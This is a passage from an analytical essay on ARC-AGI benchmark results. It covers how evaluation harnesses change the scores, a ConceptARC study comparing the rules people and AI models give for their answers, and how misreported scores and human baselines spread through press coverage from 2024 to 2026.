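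OpenAI's argument is similar. It trains its models to reason with access to their earlier reasoning, and it deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A test that removes the earlier reasoning measures how a model performs without something it normally has. This also answers TNW's objection that the 99.9 percent belongs to "an assembled system" while the product on sale is a model, because ChatGPT and Codex are themselves systems that retain reasoning.

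The match with human memory isn't exact, because a model can keep details word for word, at least until compaction, that a person would forget. The standard harness also lets the model write notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad. Still, taking notes is a small advantage compared with remembering one's own reasoning, so the Provider Adapter is the better choice for a comparison with people.

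ARC Prize keeps the standard harness mainly to compare models with each other. Every model gets the same minimal interface, so a company can't raise its score with a better memory system. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This doesn't show that the test treats people and models alike, though it may be a sensible requirement.

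Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case in July. In his reply, which The Decoder added to its article, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but thought this tolerable as long as they report the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize had adopted this position and promised to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

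A common interface may not be neutral even between models. When OpenAI published its results for Sol, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's models already had. Later results suggest that the standard harness disadvantages some models much more than others.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
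| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 percent | 100 percent | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 percent | 97.7 percent | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 percent | 97.5 percent | 48 |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal, and ARC Prize's results page gives the higher ones. The page doesn't specify the harness for Fable 5.2, but 97.7 percent is so far above the model's standard score that the Provider Adapter is the only plausible harness.

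The harness changes the order of the models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon almost ties with Fable 5.2 with the Provider Adapter but is more than 30 points behind it in the standard harness. Fable 5.2 may take better notes, or its training may have better prepared it to work without its earlier reasoning. An 11-point lead on 55 games could also be partly luck. The scores near 100 percent don't help rank the models because they leave almost no room for differences.

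The harness also determines whether some models appear to beat people. In the standard harness, Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8 percent, which is too close to OpenAI's estimate for the average tester to support a firm claim, although the hidden games make it likely that the model is ahead. With the Provider Adapter, its score is far above that average. Headlines can easily omit the harness, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) does when it reports the 100 percent.

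### Harnesses that do more than remember

Some developers have built software that gives a model much more help than retained reasoning does. Zeng's team created Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.3 percent in ARC Prize's harness. Both scores come from the same games, so they isolate the harness's effect much better than most comparisons do.

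Even so, part of the gain came from rerunning games. Schema's developers first ran Sol at extra-high effort, then reran at maximum effort every game on which it had scored below 80 percent, and kept the better result. ARC Prize's participants saw each game only once. The developers also ran the test themselves, on games that anyone can study in advance.

Claude Opus 5 improved by a similar amount in Nvidia's agent system, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), which lets a model decide what code to inspect, change, test and keep during a long search for a solution. Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a summary of a report in The New Stack, describes a rise from 30.2 to 100 percent "across all 25 environments and 183 levels". The number of games shows that the 100 percent is a score on the public set, whereas the 30.2 percent is Opus 5's semi-private score. TNW's article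 about Astra quotes the same rise, although it was meant to correct this kind of mismatch.

The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95 percent from a system that records each move in a log file, where the model can look up past mistakes before it writes its next plan. Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026) identifies the model as Opus 5 and again uses the semi-private score as the starting point. The 99.95 percent presumably comes from the public games, since developers can't download the hidden ones. It happens to equal GPT-6 Astra's official score, so it is especially easy to mistake for a comparable result.

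Chollet's rule would exclude Schema, which its developers designed around these games. AVO and Strands are harder to classify, because Nvidia also uses AVO to improve code for its chips and Strands is a general toolkit. Whether a harness counts as custom-made depends on how its developers adapted it, which readers can't tell from a score alone.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness of this type, PRO-LONG, which lets a model run its own code. Astra wrote a small set of tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols and check those predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter. A person who could write a route-finding program between moves would probably need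 fewer moves too.

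## Equal accuracy, different rules: people and models on ConceptARC

Two solvers can get the same share of puzzles right by following different rules. In 2025, researchers compared the rules that people and AI models gave for their answers on ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles. OpenAI's o3 got slightly more grids right than people did on their first attempt. But for more than a quarter of its correct answers, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or missed the idea behind the puzzle. For people, the share was probably below 10 percent, although gaps in the data mean it could be as high as 26 percent.

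### Puzzles grouped by concept

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) built their puzzles around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. This grouping addresses a weakness of the original ARC. A program that solves ten varied counting tasks probably can count, whereas it may solve a single one with a trick unrelated to counting.

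ConceptARC's tasks are deliberately easier than those in ARC-AGI-1. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that, with three attempts, people solved 91 percent of the test grids, the winning program from the 2020 competition solved 52 percent and GPT-4 solved 25 percent. Moskvichev's team dropped 67 of its 482 online participants for failing very simple tasks or writing nonsense explanations, so the 91 percent describes people who were making an effort.

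People got only 73 percent right on their first attempt, according to unpublished data from the same study. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used those data in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* to compare people with newer models. Those models had one attempt each, so 73 percent is the right human average to compare them with.

### How the researchers compared rules

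Beger's team, which included Mitchell, tested four reasoning models. Two came from OpenAI (o3 and o4-mini), one from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4) and one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The o3 model was the version OpenAI released in 2025, not the stronger preview. The models received the grids either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. The team tested them with and without the ability to write and run Python code. The OpenAI models ran at low and medium reasoning effort, and the other two had a budget of 16,000 tokens, chosen to roughly match medium effort. Every answer had to include a rule in words and a finished grid.

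People saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers in an editor. They described their rule only after getting the grid right, so nobody knows what rules they used for their wrong answers.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups:

- **Intended** rules capture the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- **Unintended** rules fit all the examples but miss that idea.
- **Wrong** rules don't fit the examples.

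At least two team members agreed on each label. When four of them labelled 192 rules independently, pairs gave the same label about 85 percent of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, but they still disagreed often enough that a difference of a few points between two models means little.

### The same accuracy with different rules

The table gives the percentage of test grids that each solver got right, at medium effort for the models.

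| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 70.8 | 77.7 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People, first attempt | | | 73 | |

With text, o3 and people were effectively tied, since o3 led by only about four points and its score has a standard error of at least two. At low effort, o3 scored 68.3 percent, below people. Many of Claude's grids were right but in the wrong text format. Accepting them raises its score without Python from 60.2 to 72.5 percent, which is closer to the human score.

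Despite their similar totals, o3 and people also did well on different kinds of tasks. With Python, o3 scored 80 percent on the counting tasks, compared with 61 percent for people. On "clean up" tasks, which involve removing stray cells from a pattern, o3 scored only 47 percent, compared with 89 percent for people. Beger and colleagues point out that the answer to a counting task is often just a short row of cells, while a clean-up task requires reproducing most of a large grid.

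The next table shows what kinds of rules people and models gave with their correct grids. The models received the tasks as text and could use Python. The last four columns are percentages of each solver's correct answers.

| Solver | Grids right (percent) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
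| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

In the paper's main comparison, 27 percent of o3's rules were unintended or wrong, compared with 7 percent of people's. But the judges couldn't classify almost a fifth of the human rules, because they were missing or unclear, or didn't answer the question. If all of those rules were in fact unintended or wrong, the human share would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since vague descriptions come more often from hasty typing than from strange rules. If the unclassified rules are left out, the human share is 9 percent.

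Multiplying the columns gives the share of all test grids for which a solver gave both the right grid and the intended rule. For o3 this is 0.756 × 0.727, or 55 percent. For people it is between 54 and 68 percent, and about two thirds if the unclassified rules resemble the others. People therefore probably lead o3 by more than ten points on this measure, even though their accuracy on the grids alone is similar.

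Counting both correct and incorrect grids, o3 and Claude each gave the intended rule for about 57 percent of the test grids, although o3's grid accuracy was 20 percentage points higher. Claude more often than o3 gave the right rule but failed to apply it.

Beger's team also reports that at least one person gave the intended rule on 476 of the 480 grids, whereas o3 did so on 412 with text input. This pooled comparison favours people, because typically 8 to 14 people tried each grid and o3 had only a few runs.

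### A shortcut that gives the right grid

One ConceptARC task depends on finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. A person sees which shape lies underneath. Claude instead gave a rule that picks the colour with the lowest density, meaning its number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them.

Low density can be a sign that a shape lies underneath another, because covering part of a solid shape often leaves a hole or a missing corner. Suppose a blue 3-by-3 square covers one corner of a red 4-by-4 square and hides four red cells. Red now fills 12 of the 16 cells in its rectangle, or 75 percent, while blue fills all nine of its own, so red has the lower density.

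If the blue square were replaced with a hollow blue frame, five cells wide and one cell thick, whose corner covered three red cells, the frame would fill 16 of the 25 cells in its rectangle (64 percent) and red would fill 13 of 16 (81 percent). Claude's rule would pick the frame, which is on top. Beger and colleagues found that the rule fits the task's examples and would also work on its other test grids, so testing all three grids would not have exposed it.

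Other shortcuts depend on the digits that stand for colours in the text version. In an "above and below" task, o3 gave a rule about the colour with the highest number. The numbers are arbitrary, and a person looking at the coloured picture can't see them. In both of the task's examples, the stray colour happened to have a higher number than the main one.

To see how much models rely on the digits, the team later replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark, and gave the tasks to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent on the first test and from 23 to 15 percent on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the usual format, which is plausible because the model has probably seen many ARC tasks in training. Punctuation may also be harder for a language model to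 read than digits. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would avoid that problem.

With symbols in place of digits, GPT-5.2 still scored 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1, well above the 47.8 percent that online workers averaged with one attempt. Reliance on the digits may have inflated the model's lead, but it doesn't explain all of it.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the underlying ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with two students, one who cheats and passes without knowing the subject and one who knows it but fails because of nerves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, whose failures may be deep or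 superficial.

On ConceptARC, a shortcut can produce a correct answer without the intended rule. People's scores can also overstate or understate what they understood. In a sample of human errors, Moskvichev and colleagues found many grids that were one row too large or small, and others where the person had given up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input. One person correctly copied an object into a rectangle but deleted the original, and so scored zero despite clearly understanding most of the rule.

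People's accuracy rose from 73 percent with one attempt to 91 percent with three, which also suggests that many first failures were slips, though some people may have worked out the rule only on a later try. People can also be right for the wrong reason, as they were in about 5 percent of the correct answers whose rule could be classified. Someone who guesses between two plausible answers will be right half the time.

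One can also argue that models deserve more credit. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for assuming that a method must be inferior because people don't use it. A model that adds numbers by an unusual method can still add if the method works for all numbers. On this view, a rule should be judged by whether it works on new cases, even if it isn't the one the designers intended.

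Some of the rules that Beger's team labelled unintended may still work on slightly different puzzles. In an "inside and outside" task, Gemini's rule was to remove magenta cells that touch a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The rule doesn't use the words "inside" or "outside", but being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is a good definition of being outside. Claude's density rule, however, fails when a hollow shape is on top. The paper puts both rules in the same group, so o3's 21 percent rate of unintended rules doesn't measure how many of its rules would fail on such puzzles.

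### When the models see images

People did the puzzles as images, and the models did far worse than people in that format. None of the models reached 10 percent without Python, but o3 got 29 percent when it could use Python, probably because it could measure the grid with image-processing code.

These scores understate what the models had worked out. With images and Python, o3 gave the intended rule on 40 percent of the test grids but got 29 percent right. The figures were 23.5 and 5.8 percent for Gemini, and 14.4 and 6.9 percent for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. The researchers found such visual errors in 49 percent of o3's answers and 77 percent of Gemini's.

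The same problem occurs in other puzzle tests. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examined models' written reasoning on three sets of visual puzzles and traced about 80 percent of their failures to misreading the images.

Poor visual perception doesn't explain the whole gap, however. People gave the intended rule on at least 54 percent of the grids, well above o3's 40 percent, even though the human figure excludes cases where someone understood the rule but drew the grid wrong.

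No one has given people the puzzles as rows of digits, so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that text is unfair to people and images are unfair to models. People given digits might use numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues accept this but say they are disputing a different claim, that a high score on the text version proves human-like abstraction.

### Whether the written rule is the real one

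A model may reach its grid one way and then write a rule that sounds reasonable. The researchers checked whether each model's rule matched its own grid, and with text it did in 92 to 98 percent of cases. A match excludes rules unrelated to the answer, but it can't show that the rule produced the answer, because a model could also find a matching rule afterwards. People's rules have the same weakness, since people wrote them after learning that their grids were right.

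A single written rule is also a poor guide to how a model will approach the same puzzle next time. When the team ran three models three times each on 48 test grids, the overall share of each type of rule hardly changed, but only about 55 percent of the grids had the same type of rule in all three runs. The 27 percent figure for o3 is therefore more reliable than any one example of its shortcuts.

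Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem by testing whether newer models can use a rule in new cases. *PotARCin*, also from Mitchell's group, gave five models the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asked them to do five more things with each rule:

1. write a program that carries it out;
2. judge whether new pairs of grids follow it;
3. invent a new pair;
4. repair a faulty pair;
5. work backwards from an output to a possible input.

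The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The share of tasks on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary accuracy. On 50 new tasks, this share was between 1 and 8 percent.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a solver with an independent 80 percent chance on each of five tests would pass all five only 33 percent of the time. More tellingly, the models often didn't follow rules they had stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for the rule but then failed one of three other tests, its failed answer on the training tasks agreed with its own program only 21 percent of the time.

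The other study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), used a program to generate 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per task. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 percent of the grids but got all ten right on only 23 percent of the tasks. If the model solved either all or none of the grids in each task, the second figure would also be 63.5 percent. If it had an independent 63.5 percent chance of solving each grid, the figure would be about 1 percent. The actual figure is between these two, which suggests that the model often had a rule that covered only some cases, or applied a good rule unreliably.

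The reasoning models got an average of 54 percent of the grids right on the original ConceptARC, compared with 31 percent on the new tasks. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Mondorf and colleagues also found that tasks calling for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar patterns inside the models even when the puzzles looked different. This is evidence of some real abstraction, although the researchers haven't shown that the models use these patterns to find their answers.

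Neither study measured how ordinary people do on its new tests. People might also state a rule correctly and then break it, or get nine grids out of ten right and the last one wrong. The models tested are no longer the strongest, and nobody has published a comparison of GPT-6.2's rules with people's.

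## What inconsistent figures do to public understanding of progress

Anyone who followed ARC-AGI only through headlines from 2024 to 2026 saw AI scores rise and then fall sharply more than once. The scores fell mostly because a new version of the test was introduced, and the best scores rose quickly within each version. Wrong comparisons added to the confusion by making AI look weaker than it was in some cases and stronger in others. The extent to which this changed what people believe about AI is inferred rather than measured.

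### The same scores in two arrangements

The second column of this table lists eight scores in the order a casual reader would have seen them. The columns on the right give each actual result, in percent, under the version it belongs to. All of these results come from semi-private sets.

| Date | Headline | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 85 percent | o3 preview | 75.7 or 87.5 | | |
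| April 2025 | 53 percent | Released o3, medium effort | 53 | | |
| April 2025 | 3 percent | Released o3, medium effort | | 3.0 | |
| December 2025 | 54 percent | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | | 54 | |
| February 2026 | 85 percent | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | | About 85 | |
| March 2026 | Under 1 percent | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | | | 0.37 (standard harness) |
| July 2026 | 7.8 percent | GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 7.8 (standard harness) |
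| September 2026 | 99.9 percent | GPT-6 Astra | | | 99.9 (Provider Adapter), 62.7 (standard harness) |

The headline column falls three times. The drop from 53 to 3 percent compares the same model at the same effort level in the same month, so it measures how much harder ARC-AGI-2 was. The drop from 85 to under 1 percent also reflects a change of benchmark version. Only the first drop, from 85 to 53 percent, happened on a single version, and it occurred because OpenAI had released a different model under the same name. The released model had never scored 85 percent.

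Sorted by test, the leading results look like this:

| Test and conditions | Scores in order (percent) |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private, models alone | 5 (GPT-4o, mid-2024), 75.7 (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-1, private, offline contest | 33 (June 2024), 55.5 (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 3.0 (April 2025), 54 (December 2025), about 85 (February 2026), 95.8 (December 2026) |
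| ARC-AGI-2, private, offline contest | 24.0 (2025), 91.25 (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private, standard harness | 0.37 (March 2026), 7.8 (July), 62.7 (September), 81.2 (December) |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private, Provider Adapter | 99.9 (September 2026), 100 (December) |

The starting figure of 33 percent for the 2024 contest comes from ARC Prize (2024), in its announcement of the winners.

Scores rise in every row, and models passed 75 percent sooner on the later tests. This took five years on ARC-AGI-1 and about eleven months on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 it took about six months with the Provider Adapter and under nine in the standard harness. The comparison is rough, since a percentage on ARC-AGI-3 measures something else, but it suggests that progress is speeding up, contrary to the impression the headlines gave. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder reported the test creators' view that scores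 below 1 percent showed how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. Six months later the best score in the same harness was 62.7 percent.

The headline score will probably drop again within months. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. If models start as low on it as they did on the last two versions, the headline score will fall from 100 percent to almost nothing while the models stay the same or improve.

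Sorting by version isn't always enough, either. In early December 2026 a reader could have found four different, correct scores for ARC-AGI-3:

- 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness;
- 100 percent for the same model with the Provider Adapter;
- 72.56 percent for Tufa Labs, which won the offline contest;
- 75.56 percent for a system that Frieder entered in the contest, on its public leaderboard.

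Frieder's system ran a compressed open model on one GPU for nine hours. Its score is higher than GPT-6.2's 70.3 percent, but this doesn't show that the open model plays better, because the two were tested under different conditions. Frieder's agents can run code and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, while GPT-6.2 had only its own notes in the standard harness. The time limits were also different, and the games may have been different too.

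### How one wrong sentence spread

In December 2024, Bennett and Perrier wrote in The Conversation that o3 had scored 85 percent, level with the average person. The score was wrong, and the figure given for the average person was the prize threshold. The Conversation lets other outlets republish its articles under a Creative Commons licence, and at least seven sites reprinted the sentence without changing the 85 percent or the "average human score".

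Two of the copies appeared before the end of December. The Lifeboat Foundation (2024) reposted the opening paragraphs, and Telecomlive's *OpenAI’s o3 system has reached human level on a test* (2024) consists of little more than the first paragraph. Readers who read only these excerpts saw the claim without the article's later section on how much about o3 remained unknown. PsyPost ran the full text in January 2025.

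Some editors did make changes, though not to the numbers that mattered:

- The full reprint in Madras Courier's *An AI System Has Reached Human Level ‘General Intelligence’* lost the words "on a Test for" from its title. The original headline was about a test result, and the new one is about intelligence.
- Bennett and Perrier's *An AI system has reached human level on a test*, as the Indian site News Trail ran it, has "In December 2024" in place of "On December 20", and "55 per cent" in place of "55%". Somebody edited that very sentence and left the 85 percent alone.

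The South African site Stuff kept the sentence exactly as it was, and so did InvestMacro in its copy of Bennett and Perrier.

The strongest version of the claim appears in a paraphrase, Depond's *This AI has just matched average human intelligence*, on the site Techno-Science, which cites The Conversation as its source. The body of the article is more careful than the title, since it compares o3's score with an average person's and warns that o3 still fails at tasks people find simple. But the site also links to versions in French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. The contest record had risen by more than 20 points in the six months before o3, but Depond writes that earlier models "were capped at 55%", which suggests they had hit a ceiling.

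The coverage began with a wrong score, followed by a headline that left out the test and then a claim about intelligence in general. ARC Prize had published o3's real scores before the first copy appeared, and *H-ARC* had already reported the human average. Checking either would have exposed the problem. I suspect republication makes such a check less likely, because each outlet assumes that the first one did it. A correction to the original would not have reached the copies unless each outlet had made it separately.

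### Errors in both directions

Press coverage has both exaggerated and understated AI performance on ARC-AGI. The Conversation's sentence, for example, understated the result of o3, which scored well above the average online worker.

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 with the claim that humans score 100 percent and frontier AI 0.26 percent. The average participant would have scored well below 100 percent, so the comparison overstated the gap between AI and people, which was still large but less than 99.7 points. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mike Knoop, repeats the comparison in its headline and opening line.

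ARC Prize has since described the human result more accurately. In April its "core claim" was that people can solve every game, and it said at least two people had beaten each one, "typically five or more" out of about ten. ARC Prize's records confirm this for 16 of the 25 public games. In September it wrote that humans "can solve 100% of the environments", where the word "can" makes the claim a statement about the games instead of a score.

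Other comparisons made AI look better than it was. The Decoder called Poetiq's 75 percent on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks "well beyond human level", using a human average that was probably six points too low for those tasks. OpenAI compared 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, but the two scores came from different harnesses.

NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its AVO system "Reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3", without naming the set in the headline. The line below it describes a rise from "a 30% model baseline", so the later summaries that mixed semi-private and public scores had copied NVIDIA's mistake. When a headline omits the set, readers can guess it from who measured the score. According to *Schema* (2026), the paper on the Schema harness, ARC Prize does not release the hidden games for general academic use, so a result that a developer measured alone almost always comes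 from the 25 public games.

In these cases, mistakes about the human number tend to make AI look worse, because people usually cite 85 or 100 percent, and both are above the human averages. Misreported model scores tend to be too favorable, because easier test sets and more helpful harnesses raise scores, and companies have a reason to publish the highest one. The Poetiq case is an exception because the human number was too low, which made AI look better.

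The two kinds of error don't cancel out. A reader who saw the 0.26 percent figure in March 2026 and the 99.9 percent figure in September was misled first about how far AI was from people, then about how much the model had improved. Together, the figures suggest that AI went from almost no ability to near perfection in half a year. In one harness, the score made a smaller but still remarkable rise, from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent.

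Corrections can also go too far. The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes the score entirely to the harness. An EconoTimes headline the following month was better because it gave both of Astra's scores and made clear that the test conditions differed.

### What readers concluded

A search found no experiments on how benchmark headlines change people's beliefs about AI. The number of times a sentence was copied does not measure how many people read it or were persuaded by it.

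The nearest evidence is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a survey of 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public on what they expected from AI within ten years. Both groups thought it fairly likely that AI would be able to optimize itself, with average ratings of 58 for the experts and 45 for the public on a scale that includes negative values. They differed much more on whether this would be useful, which the experts rated at 58 and the public at 12. The survey didn't cover what participants had read about test scores, so it can't show how much headlines influenced these answers, if at all.

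A few sources hint at how individual readers understood the numbers. Depond's title is one, if it reflects what Depond took from the original article. Another is a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, whose writer noticed that ARC Prize's leaderboard gave people 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The writer traced the 98 percent to one person's score, while the 100 percent is pooled across people. Listed together, the two figures make the second test look slightly easier for people.

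The same writer also tried to work out how high AI scores could go. If people averaged only about half, many puzzles might be ambiguous, which would limit AI scores too, or they might just be hard, in which case AI could approach 100 percent. The writer leaned towards the second explanation but was still surprised when Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85 percent, and predicted that no system would ever pass 95 percent. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8 percent. The writer had studied the technical paper carefully, but the published human figures still left the maximum unclear.

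Researchers could test this cheaply by showing randomly chosen groups the same o3 result, each next to a different human score (60, 85 or 100 percent), then asking whether the model does better than most people and how soon they expect AI to do various jobs. I expect the human score would clearly affect answers to the first question. Its effect on the second is much harder to predict, because people's expectations about jobs depend on far more than one puzzle test.

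### Standards for human baselines

Researchers have proposed rules that would have prevented several of these errors. Most of the section on human baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is also relevant outside chemistry and biology, so the table applies its main criteria to the three largest human studies of ARC-AGI.

| Criterion | ARC-AGI-1 (H-ARC) | ARC-AGI-2 (San Diego) | ARC-AGI-3 (San Francisco) |
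|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,729 | 407 | 458, 486 or about 500 |
| Who took part | Online workers | Paid volunteers with varied jobs | Paid members of the public |
| Human figure of the same kind as a model's score | Average of 60.2 percent with two attempts | Averages of 60 and 66 percent, but 100 percent on the leaderboard | No average from ARC Prize; OpenAI estimates 48 percent on public games |
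| Uncertainty | 52.4 to 65.4 percent, allowing for dropout | No range with the 60 percent | No average to give a range for |
| Testing conditions | No time limit per task, $10 plus a small bonus | 90 minutes, $5 per solved task | 90 minutes, at most 30 per game, $5 per finished game |
| Main differences from the model's test | People learned whether their first answer was wrong | Solving one of several grids could count as solving a task | People saw pictures and remembered their earlier reasoning |

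H-ARC does best, mainly because it reports an average for the official number of attempts, with an honest range around it. The ARC-AGI-3 study falls short on even the first criterion, because ARC Prize has published three different counts of participants. The counts may cover different stages of testing, and the difference hardly affects the results, but a reader can't tell which is right.

Under one of STREAM's rules, developers should briefly justify using a human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score. ARC Prize has a good justification for its 100 percent figure, which is that the puzzles must be solvable. That explanation should appear next to the number on every chart, because most people will never open the technical paper.

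STREAM also says that when a test has no human baseline, developers should explain why a comparison with people wouldn't be suitable or feasible, and offer another reference point such as expert judgement. This applies to the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, which has no published human average. A chart of results on that set should either omit the human line or label it as coming from the public tasks.

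Companies only partly follow such rules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three frontier model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

A newer checklist, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), recommends calibrating baselines before a test begins and explaining how developers control later revisions. Revisions can mislead readers. The paper *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, now describes the median baseline that ARC Prize adopted in April, so someone who uses it to interpret the 0.26 percent score from March will probably apply the wrong formula.

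"Human level" can also mean different things in different charts of the same paper. Han and colleagues tested their harness on three benchmarks and documented the human reference for each. On ARC-AGI-3 it is the median among people who finished a level. On AI GameStore, a collection of games that 106 people played online, it is the median among everyone who played, set to 100. On the visual puzzles of Baby Vision it is the average accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, which was 92.3 percent. Matching the ARC-AGI-3 reference therefore means playing as efficiently as people who succeeded, while matching the AI GameStore reference requires only an ordinary result among all players, including those who failed.

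### A correctly reported score

A news story has no room for a table of criteria, but one sentence can hold the version, the set, the test conditions and the kind of human figure:

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, at maximum reasoning effort in ARC Prize's standard harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, which are easier.
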